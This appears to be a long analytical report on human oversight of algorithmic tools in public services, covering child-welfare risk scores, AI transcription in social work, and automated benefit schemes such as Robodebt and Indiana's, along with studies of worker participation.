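The last row assumes that the county investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. That would be 58% of all the children, well above the share that staff chose, and some of the wider gap between Black and white children comes from investigating more children overall. But the relative difference would also have been larger, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% when staff used the tool.

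The table also shows that staff with the tool did about as well on this measure as staff without it. The study is good evidence against letting the tool decide by itself, which the county never planned to do, but it is much weaker evidence that staff do better with the tool than without it.

The correction also reversed a finding on accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often than staff. In the new one, it was right 2 points less often. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to the test because it judges staff on how well they predict the outcomes the tool is designed to predict, which staff are not trying to do.

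*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) reports that most of the workers had not set out to reduce disparities. They read a parent's record to understand the present situation and did not count every entry against the family. One said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A model that counts past contact with jails and courts will tend to give higher scores to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods, so a worker who ignores an old conviction can narrow a racial gap even when they aren't thinking about race.

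### How staff used the score

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours in the Allegheny office with nine call screeners and four supervisors. They asked staff to think aloud while making decisions, and interviewed them afterwards. The tool had been in use for five years by then, but many staff still found it a source of tension.

Four things shaped how much screeners relied on the tool: what they knew about a case that the data did not contain, what they believed the tool did well and badly, pressure from the organisation about how to use it, and their awareness that it predicted something other than what they had to decide. The tool predicted whether a child would be removed within two years, while a screener has to judge whether today's allegation calls for a visit. A child can be quite safe today but have a family history that makes later removal more likely.

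The study explains reasons well but doesn't show how common they are. The researchers watched 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool. Staff may also have taken more care with an observer beside them. Two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, a little over six minutes each, and each decision involved a case report, a screener's recommendation and a score. That left some time to disagree but little to go back through the records.

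### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies looked back at decisions staff had already made. *Better Together* reports a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, run by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly chose which families reported to the county would have a score available. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. They could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

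Grimon and Mills followed the children through hospital records across the state. Admissions involving an injury were 21% lower in the group with scores, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six types of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, and the corresponding probability was just under 5%. The researchers had named the six types in advance, but not how they would combine them. The evidence of a benefit is fairly good, but it comes from one trial with results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the trial needs repeating.

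Teams with the score chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of children in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other group. Notes from the meetings may explain why, since teams with a score wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes. The score seems to have reduced the work of piecing together the family's history, which left teams more attention for the new allegation.

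Their disagreements with the tool also turned out well. Teams decided not to investigate some cases where the child got the highest score, 20. These children later did almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the hospital index when teams could not see the scores, but only 0.1 worse when teams could see them. An agency that measured success by how often staff followed the tool would have missed this difference.

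The designers had made it easy for staff to see what they could add. The model used past records but not the current call, so all the staff involved knew something that the score did not reflect. Training included cases where following the score would be wrong. For example, state law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a very low score.

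The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because the law would not have allowed it. The researchers instead estimated how such a group might have done, using assumptions that favoured the tool. Children's health was still slightly better with teams using the tool than in the estimate for the tool alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The contrast on fairness was clearer, because the tool alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than staff did without it. Only about 170 of the children were Black, too few to conclude much about that group.

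A group of five people discussing each report is also a strong check, and a lone worker with six minutes may not do as well. The trial is part of a research programme led by people who designed these tools, but Grimon and Mills registered it beforehand and used hospital data that the designers did not have.

### Whether overrides add bias or inconsistency

Managers can reasonably object that if staff can overrule the score, two families with the same history may get different treatment depending on who answers the phone. Overrides can also be biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of US bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black, which widened the racial gap.

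*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the objection in child welfare. It compared 79,725 Allegheny reports from before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Most of the reduction came from the reports where the tool limited screeners' discretion most, those with the highest scores, which are investigated by default unless a supervisor approves closing them. The gap among those reports fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds. The gaps also varied less among the 29 screeners whom the researchers could follow.

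Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose. The overall improvement shrank in later years, though it lasted for the reports with the highest scores. The default also burdens families, because more of the high-scoring reports now lead to an investigation after which no child is removed. Fewer lead to the opposite mistake, in which the county does nothing and has to remove a child within six months.

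These findings seem to conflict with the corrected figures from Cheng and colleagues, in which the gap barely changed, but different methods may explain this. Cheng and colleagues counted children over about three and a half years, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over almost ten years and adjusted for the type of allegation. Both results are compatible with a tool that did some good as a default but would have done harm if it had been used alone to make decisions.

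So the objection is partly right. Unlimited discretion left large differences between screeners, and a default reduced them. But staff could still overrule the default, and in the tool's first months they overruled about a third of the mandatory labels. There is no sign in Allegheny or Colorado that overrides, taken together, made decisions less fair than the tool alone would have. This is weak evidence about any one screener, and an agency should check who benefits from its own staff's overrides before assuming the same is true there.

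The Allegheny tool is still in use. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as supporting screeners and supervisors without replacing their judgement. The county has updated the model several times since 2016, so the figures above describe earlier versions and, in part, earlier staff. The county now says the score estimates a child's chance of "experiencing harm", but according to Rittenhouse and colleagues the model predicts removal by a court. The child welfare system helps bring about removals, and a screener who knows this has better grounds for questioning a score. Oregon stopped using a similar tool and California dropped plans for one, both partly over concerns about racial equity.

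### Transcription and who answers for the record

A social worker who uses an AI transcription tool gets several pages of fluent text, rather than a score to overrule, and has to find what is wrong or missing. *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, covers how social workers deal with this. The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils who had used the tools, and also spoke to senior staff who buy and evaluate them, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). The councils were in England and Scotland, and the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care.

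Many of the social workers liked the tools and reported less time on administration, better relationships with clients and a better balance between work and home, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. Imogen Parker of the institute accepts that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), an article about the study, that this depends on proper review, along with regulation, testing and guidance.

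The errors can be serious. CARE (2026) reports that some official records have contained false warnings that a person was thinking about suicide. Such a warning could send a crisis team to someone who does not need one, or turn up years later in a dispute over where a child should live. It is also difficult to remove once other professionals have copied it into their own files. Leaving a real mention of suicide out of a draft could be worse, and is harder to spot because there is no odd sentence to notice.

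The report's fourth main finding, quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, is that social workers disagreed about how reliable the tools were and what keeping a human in the loop required. One person might read a draft for anything that looks strange, while another checks it line by line against her notes. Both can truthfully tell the council that they reviewed it, though the first will probably miss far more errors.

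The interviews show that certain kinds of mistakes happen and how people deal with them. They can't give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct notes and people remember a false suicide warning far better than a wrong date. The study also can't compare councils or products, because it included only about two social workers per council.

To measure rare errors, a council has to check a large sample of notes against the recordings. If one note in 1,000 contains a false warning about suicide, it would have to check about 3,000 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, it would have to check about 30,000. Even at the lower rate, if the 85 local authorities that use these tools each produced 500 notes a week, together they would put about four false warnings into people's records every week.

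Councils do not seem to be examining AI transcription tools very closely. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling their approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that councils' assessments put efficiency ahead of what happens to the people in the records. They do this partly because time saved is easy to measure.

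For now, social workers take full responsibility for the AI's output, often without much training or guidance. There are good reasons to hold them responsible. They were at the visit, and a client who finds a mistake needs a named person to complain to. Fewer people would also read the drafts if nobody had to answer for them.

But the social worker did not choose the product, write the template or decide how many cases she would have. If the software regularly mishears a local accent, she can correct her own notes, but the same errors will keep appearing in other people's. It would be fairer to make each party responsible for the errors it can prevent. The social worker would answer for checking the facts of her own visit. The council would answer for testing the tool, training her and giving her enough time to check. If a check takes ten minutes and the council allows five, the council causes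 some of the errors she signs off. UK data protection law already makes the council, as the body that controls the records, responsible for their accuracy.

### From a correction to a change in the tool

Correcting errors case by case protects clients, but it can also hide the fault that causes them. Allegheny's screeners compensated for many of the wrong scores, and the tool went on producing them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the fault if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score. A screener who saw "previous reports: 0" for a family she had dealt with twice would have known at once that something was wrong. They also warn that staff might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

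An agency learns more if it logs overrides. Each entry needs to record what the tool produced, what the worker did and why, with a short list of reasons to choose from and space for a sentence of explanation. The agency should also ask workers for their reasons in a random sample of cases where they agreed with the tool. Otherwise agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish, and the log contains nothing about output that workers approve without reading.

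Staff also need to find out how their decisions turned out. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's screeners normally heard nothing more about a family unless a child had died or nearly died. A screener might then learn that she had been wrong not to investigate, but she would never learn that she had sent an investigator to a family for no good reason. Anyone who gets only that kind of feedback will gradually investigate more. A monthly summary of what happened after overrides, including both those that led to an investigation and those that prevented one, would give screeners a better basis for trusting or doubting the score.

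A log of overrides can also do harm. If managers rank workers by how often they disagree with the tool, workers will soon stop disagreeing. But an agency still needs to know if one worker's overrides consistently disadvantage one group of families. One solution is to leave names out of routine reports and let a professional supervisor look them up when the figures show a problem.

Logged errors change the tool only if someone has to respond to them by a deadline and has the authority to change a setting or make the vendor change it. Councils using AI transcription would also have to pool their reports of serious errors, because a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 notes will look like a fluke to any single council. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for a What Works Centre for AI in Public Services to gather evidence on impact, according to Social Work Today. Such a centre could also collect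 these reports.

Some faults need immediate action. For example, if two approved records in one week contain invented warnings about suicide, a team manager should be able to turn off automatic drafting for her team that day. A director would then decide within, say, five working days whether to restore it. A narrow pause is better than a general one because stopping a useful tool also does harm. If the Colorado results are right, switching off that risk score for a month would have left some children worse off.

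Pausing the tool also requires people who can do the work without it. If a council has already cut posts to match the expected savings, as Worcestershire proposes to do, its team managers may have the authority to stop the software but nobody left to write the notes.

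## What happened when agencies automated benefit decisions

Allegheny's screeners could open a family's records and override a score they thought was wrong. Australia, Indiana and the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg went further and took whole steps of benefits cases away from caseworkers.

None of the three used modern AI. Their systems compared databases, scanned documents, routed phone calls and applied fixed rules written in advance. A current model could read a crumpled payslip that none of them could have read. But managers had to choose which checks to drop, who had to prove what, and what happened to a person who didn't reply, and an agency that buys far better software in 2026 has to make the same choices. Fixed rules also make the old failures easier to study, because anyone can work through the calculations and see where they went wrong.

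### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office, often as one figure for the year. A scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, compared the two records. If they differed, the Department of Human Services told the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

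Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims the full amount. She then finds a job at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports that she earned $26,000 and gives the whole year as the period in which she earned it.

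| First 13 fortnights | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |
| Debt with the scheme's 10% penalty | $0 | $6,435 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, an expert adviser to the commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

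The department had evidence of this before it started. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), a summary of the commission's report. Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that almost never matches the correct figure is a poor basis for demanding money.

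### The checks that people used to do

The department had matched its records against tax data for years, but it used to treat a mismatch as a reason to review a case. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for exact pay details. In the example, an officer would have found out when the woman started work with one phone call.

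Robodebt gave recipients the job of finding evidence of their earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would reply online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

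About 60% of the people in the 2015 pilots had not responded. Some letters went to old addresses, and when people didn't reply, the system averaged their income. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times.

In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, brought back a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations. The manual step gave little protection because staff had to apply the same wrong rule. The first full version of the scheme, in 2015, had also relied on staff to process cases by hand and had greatly increased the use of averaging.

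### What staff said, and to whom

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the manual version, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process could not find all the information needed to investigate a mismatch and calculate a debt. She then took her concerns to her assistant director and director. In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official, emailed staff to say that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote to Campbell directly. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

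A former worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, said in Riotact (2023) that colleagues saw from the first day that averaging was unfair and raised it at staff meetings. Managers told them to "shut up and just do our job". Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had objected to the lack of testing as early as 2014. From early 2017 the Community and Public Sector Union wrote to ministers and executives and published open letters, but received little meaningful response.

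The staff who gave evidence were right to warn about averaging, although the commission cautioned that they might not be representative. Managers could have tested the warnings by having officers recalculate just a few hundred debts from payslips.

Senior officials hardly needed Taylor to tell them this, because they had the 95% figure. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Later, tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department complied in those cases but carried on with the rest. Frontline staff had the right information and several ways to pass it upwards, but they could not make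 anyone act on it.

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped raising debts from averaged data alone in November, nearly three years after Taylor's email to Campbell.

### What the scheme cost

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

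The scheme also failed to save money. The budget had predicted savings of A$4.772 billion, but the scheme delivered A$406 million, about a twelfth of that. It cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, so the public lost A$565 million. Compensation added about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million.

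Automation didn't remove the work. The online system performed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of contract and agency workers to answer enquiries. Compliance officers had once spent their time establishing facts, but staff now spent theirs talking to distressed people about debts that nobody could explain. Some told the commission that they hadn't been adequately trained for callers who talked about suicide.

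### Indiana replaces the caseworker with a queue

In 2006 Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to process applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance, under a ten-year contract eventually worth $1.3 billion. Governor Mitch Daniels wanted a change because, he said, the existing system had high error rates, fraud, poor working conditions and very poor service. He also accused caseworkers of colluding with clients (Eubanks 2013, *Caseworkers vs Computers*).

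Until then, a family had dealt with a particular caseworker at a county office. IBM described its design as replacing 107 independent offices with four service centres and their satellite offices. People applied online, by phone or by fax, and the system scanned their documents and sent each task to whichever employee was free. Most eligibility workers moved from the state to a contractor, and those who stayed in the job handled tasks instead of families. A caseworker who had known a family for years might have noticed an unsigned page and phoned them. Under the new system, a missing signature could lead to a letter refusing benefits for "failure to cooperate" without saying what was missing.

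Complaints about long waits, lost documents and wrong refusals followed (Louisville Public Media, 2017). Some of this was predictable, because nearly identical projects in Florida in 2004 and Texas in 2005 had produced similar results, according to The Nation. Florida had cut its welfare staff by 40%.

Indiana stopped the rollout after reaching about two-thirds of its counties, which let researchers compare those counties with the rest. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, found that a year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food stamps, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid. The people who lost existing benefits tended to be needier, which suggests that the procedure itself drove many of them out, and that the state wasn't just removing people who didn't qualify.

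There is much less evidence of what caseworkers told their managers in Indiana than in Australia. Objecting was difficult because Governor Daniels had already presented caseworkers as part of the problem, so a warning that families needed a named caseworker would have sounded like a plea to keep the job. Although self-interest was part of it, the warning was correct. Daniels later conceded that replacing caseworkers with call centres "just didn't work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011). He cancelled the contract in October 2009, and the state then brought back local caseworkers alongside the call centres.

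Indiana and IBM sued each other over who was to blame. IBM won the first trial in 2012, but the state's Supreme Court later held that the company had broken the contract. Fortune's *IBM to Appeal Order to Pay $78 Million to Indiana* (2017) reported that IBM called a 2017 order to pay damages "contradicted by the facts and the law". Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019) reported that the court ordered IBM to pay more than $70 million in 2019. The money went to the state rather than to families who had lost their benefits.

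### Trelleborg's robot and Kungsbacka's resignations

Supporters of automation usually cite the case of Trelleborg, in southern Sweden. Swedish municipalities pay social assistance, a last-resort benefit for people who can't support themselves. Trelleborg used robotic process automation to check applications against tax and municipal records, calculate the amount and issue decisions. A 2018 presentation by Schlyter for the municipality separates automated steps from manual ones and puts expenses above the standard amount in their own category. This division is sensible because a national standard largely determines the basic amount, while a request for new glasses requires someone's judgement.

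The municipality's entry in an OECD innovation collection reports that handling time fell from ten days to one. UiPath, a software company, gives the earlier average as eight days, with some cases taking 20. The municipality and UiPath both have a reason to promote the project, but a large improvement seems likely, and a decision nine days sooner matters a great deal to somebody with no money for food.

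The speed of the decisions is little evidence of whether they were right. The number of people receiving assistance also fell substantially, and the municipality cut its caseworkers from 11 to three, according to the Eticas Foundation. Some recipients probably found work sooner, since Trelleborg had also changed its approach. Schlyter's slides contrast a "social perspective", centred on the right to support, with a "labour market perspective", centred on self-sufficiency. Other people may have given up or been wrongly refused. To tell these explanations apart, the municipality would have to check a sample of refusals and find out what happened to those applicants.

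Accounts of the staff's role also differ. The slides list "employee-driven innovations" among the municipality's strengths. Ranerup's *Digital discretion*, a study of automated social assistance in Sweden, found mainly positive effects on officials' use of discretion. But a union representing social workers complained to the parliamentary ombudsman after struggling to find out how Trelleborg's software reached its decisions, and a journalist had to go to court to obtain the source code.

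When Kungsbacka, a town 300 kilometres further north, introduced the same model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. Some came back, but most did not, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*. Their local union representative said they left because the automated part might be illegal and because the reorganisation would move financial aid from social services to the department of work.

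The legal objection was reasonable. Sweden changed its local government law in 2022 to let municipalities automate such decisions, a change it might not have needed if the law had already been clear. The second objection was about the purpose of the service, and better software could not have resolved it. A social worker who discusses the rent with a father may learn that he has started drinking again, while an employment adviser may ask only about his job applications.

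A later version of the AlgorithmWatch article reports that Kungsbacka had not introduced full automation as of early 2020. The resignations and the legal doubts may both have contributed. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "voice", trying to change an organisation from within, and "exit", leaving it. Exit got the attention of Kungsbacka's managers, but the town also lost most of the people who could have explained what the new model was getting wrong.

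### Whether listening to staff would have been enough

| Case | Task taken from caseworkers | What staff did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Checking earnings with the person and the employer | Warned managers, the secretary and, through their union, ministers | The scheme continued until recipients went to court |
| Indiana | Following one family's case from start to finish | Few warnings on record | Governor cancelled the contract in 2009 |
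| Trelleborg | Routine checks, calculations and decisions | Helped with innovations, according to the municipality; a union sought details of the software | Faster decisions and fewer caseworkers |
| Kungsbacka | The same, if fully automated | Objected, and 12 of 16 left | No full automation by early 2020 |

Robodebt is strong evidence that frontline staff can spot a serious fault years before their managers admit it, but it is a poor guide to how often staff are right, because inquiries look for ignored warnings only after something has failed. Suppose staff object to eight out of ten new systems, and three of those eight fail. An inquiry into each failure would find a warning that managers had ignored, but nobody would investigate the other five systems, where the warnings were mistaken.

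No one can show that consulting Taylor and her colleagues in 2015 would have prevented the harm. The government wanted to save A$1.7 billion over five years through a wider package that relied mainly on Robodebt, and it could not do so without averaging. The idea itself came from employees in the department's compliance branch, who were under pressure to pursue more debts. Inviting staff to help design a scheme does little good if managers choose the participants and have already set the savings target.

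Senior officials and ministers, well above the frontline, were among those blamed. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading officials during preparation of the Cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had concluded that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, allowed Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption investigation found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, and he says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that it cleared him of misleading Cabinet in this way. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the new settlement, referred to "ministerial incompetence" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth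 of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff when the agency designs new programmes, and a process for managers to review and answer their feedback. It also recommended that senior executives spend some time in frontline jobs. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. These changes would make it harder for a manager to claim ignorance, but they don't give staff the power to stop anything. Other recommendations might do more when managers know about a fault and prefer to hide it. For example, the commission wanted agencies to make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and it wanted Cabinet proposals to include the relevant legal advice.

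### New Zealand's 2026 law

New Zealand's Parliament passed a bill on 29 May 2026 that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under provisions of benefit law that the act specifies, with "appropriate safeguards". The bill became law on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

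In the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister, Louise Upston, says the aim is to deliver support efficiently, consistently and sustainably, and that eligibility rules stay the same. The ministry expects automation to improve accuracy and reduce the burden on frontline staff. It has also said that the changes won't involve generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). That describes current plans, but the phrase "automated electronic system" is broad enough to cover much more than fixed rules.

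The official disclosure statement, the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), sets out three uses:

- In yearly benefit reviews, the system continues a payment if the client confirms that the ministry's information is correct, and suspends it if she doesn't reply in time.
- In medical reviews, it processes certificates for two of the main benefits when the client declares no changes, and again suspends payment if there is no reply.
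- When a child turns 18, it removes the child from the caregiver's benefit unless she has shown that the child is still a dependent student.

Staff still handle cases where a client reports a change. They also have to look first at some cases where a client has gone unusually long without reporting one, such as three years with no declared change in income or housing costs. Clients should normally get at least 20 working days' notice and can reply online, by phone or by post. If the ministry finds unintended bias that it can't sufficiently reduce, its own standard requires substantial human involvement.

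These are improvements on Robodebt, because Parliament has authorised the automation and the system uses facts the client has confirmed instead of estimating her fortnightly earnings. The greater risk is that eligible people lose money because they missed a letter or couldn't produce a document, as happened in Indiana. The ministry can cancel most benefits if the client hasn't replied after eight weeks.

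Green Party spokesperson Menéndez March (2026) called the law a deliberate choice to make help harder to get in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*. The ministry's stated purpose is different, but part of the expected saving depends on payments stopping. The wider package should save NZ$158 million over five years, though the only part of this bill that saves money directly is the change for 18-year-olds, at about NZ$20.5 million. Some of the stopped payments would have gone to families who no longer qualified, but others may have gone to families who still did.

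The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about giving the ministry such a general power. Crimp explained in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that the bill skipped the select committee stage, when the public can comment, because Parliament passed it under urgency. The ministry acknowledged that it had not consulted Māori on the proposals, although Māori are over-represented among its clients. Its account of consultation mentions other agencies and official advisers, but not frontline staff or the Public Service Association, the union that represents many of them. Almost three years after the Robodebt report, the ministry was asked whether any published inquiry or evaluation had informed the policy or was relevant to it, and it answered no.

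The law took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*. Staff can still influence how the ministry uses it. Suppose the system reviews 100,000 people and 5% don't reply. It would suspend 5,000 benefits, and if 60% of those people still qualified, 3,000 would lose income they were entitled to. The ministry can learn what percentage actually still qualify only by contacting a sample of people who didn't reply, including those who never call to complain. Caseworkers could make those calls before the eight weeks run out and record why each person didn't reply.

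## Whether worker involvement changes quality, autonomy and job design

Robodebt shows that managers can do great harm by ignoring their staff, but not that involving staff usually makes a service or a job better. Many people who study workplaces believe it does. Kochan and colleagues write that "early and genuine frontline engagement improves outcomes" in their account of Kaiser's AI talks, but they finished it before anyone could see what the agreement achieved. Testing the claim properly would require knowing how the same tool would have worked in the same office if managers had never asked the staff about it.

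Involving workers could help because they know things the designers don't, for example that school cleaners in their area earn nothing in August. It could also help because people are more willing to use a tool they helped choose, even if their suggestions changed nothing. Workers with enough power can also block harmful uses of AI, or demand a cap on caseloads in return for their agreement.

Workers' knowledge, unlike their acceptance of the tool or their power, makes the tool itself more accurate. Acceptance helps clients if the tool is good but hurts them if it is bad, since staff who chose a risk score may be slower to doubt it. Workers can use their power to protect clients or themselves, and sometimes a single demand does both.

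### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose 100 agencies buy the same tool, and consulting staff makes no difference to how well it works. Fifty of the agencies are well run. Of these, 80% consult their staff and 70% succeed with the tool, whether or not they consulted. Of the fifty badly run agencies, 20% consult and 30% succeed.

| | Agencies | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted staff | 50 | 31 | 62% |
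| Did not consult staff | 50 | 19 | 38% |

In a survey of these agencies, those that consulted workers would have a success rate 24 percentage points higher, but good management would account for the entire difference. Bias could also make consultation look harmful, because a director who expects trouble with a tool may hold more meetings about it.

Another problem with surveys of workers is that those who like their new software may be more likely to remember managers asking for their opinion than those who hate it.

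Random assignment deals with differences in management, because well-run and badly run offices are equally likely to end up in either group. When randomising isn't possible, economists look for a law that gives workers a voice in some firms but not in similar ones. Adjusting for known differences between workplaces is a weaker remedy, since few surveys contain a good measure of how well an office is run.

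### A pyjama factory in Virginia

The most famous experiment took place in 1947 at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. The factory was changing some jobs to cut costs, and workers usually resented such changes because they were paid by the piece and had to build up their speed again. Coch, the factory's personnel manager, and French, a psychologist, compared several ways of introducing the new jobs (*Overcoming Resistance to Change*, 1948).

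Managers told a control group of 18 pressers about their new job and piece rate, then took questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help design their new job and set its piece rate. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven, every worker took part directly. The more say the workers had, the faster their output recovered, and the groups with direct participation eventually produced about 14% more than before. Three of the 18 pressers quit within 40 days, and nobody in the other three groups did.

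The groups were tiny, so this result is less decisive than it sounds. If quitting had nothing to do with participation, all three leavers would still have come from the control group about 5% of the time. The groups also differed from the start. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, point out that the pressers already had a reputation for holding down output and turning on a colleague who worked too fast. Managers explained the need for savings more vividly to the other groups, so a better explanation may account for part of the result. Coch and French later let the 13 remaining pressers take part fully in another job change, and their output recovered quickly. This makes the group's character a less likely explanation, although some of the unhappiest pressers had left by then.

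Earlier, at the same factory, another psychologist, Alexander Bavelas, had reported that groups produced more when they set their own targets. When French tried to repeat this, he got "very different" results, which he blamed on his own inexperience with democratic leadership.

The workers' union had a more basic objection. Its head of engineering said nobody had told it about the experiment, although it had represented the staff since the end of 1946. The company had already decided to make the jobs cheaper, and workers could influence only how it did so. Desmond and Wilson therefore treat Harwood as a warning to researchers who assume that workers and managers want the same things. A county that budgets for fewer posts and then asks caseworkers to help introduce a transcription tool would be in much the same position.

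A later laboratory experiment more cleanly isolated the effect of having a say. *Workplace Democracy in the Lab* (2011) reports that groups who voted on how they would be paid for a task worked harder than groups who had no vote. This is good evidence that people respond to how a decision is made as well as to the decision itself. But the task was short and, unlike much work in human services, did not affect anyone's benefits.

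### Why a little control goes a long way

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports experiments that are closer to a caseworker's use of a score. Participants guessed how well real high-school students had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more for accuracy. They could rely on a statistical model instead, but the researchers told them that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

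In a laboratory study with 288 participants, 32% chose to use a model's estimates when they had to accept all of them. The share was 76% when they could move each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates. Participants who could make changes also earned more, because more of them used the model and its estimates were better than their own.

In an online study with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it, 68% when they could adjust it by up to 2 percentiles, and 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10. In a third study, with 818 participants, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and had a higher opinion of the model afterwards.

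These large effects from randomised experiments support the idea that control makes people accept software. They are much weaker evidence that control improves casework decisions. The participants saw the same nine facts that the model used and had no other information to add, whereas hotline screeners often know things about a family that the score leaves out.

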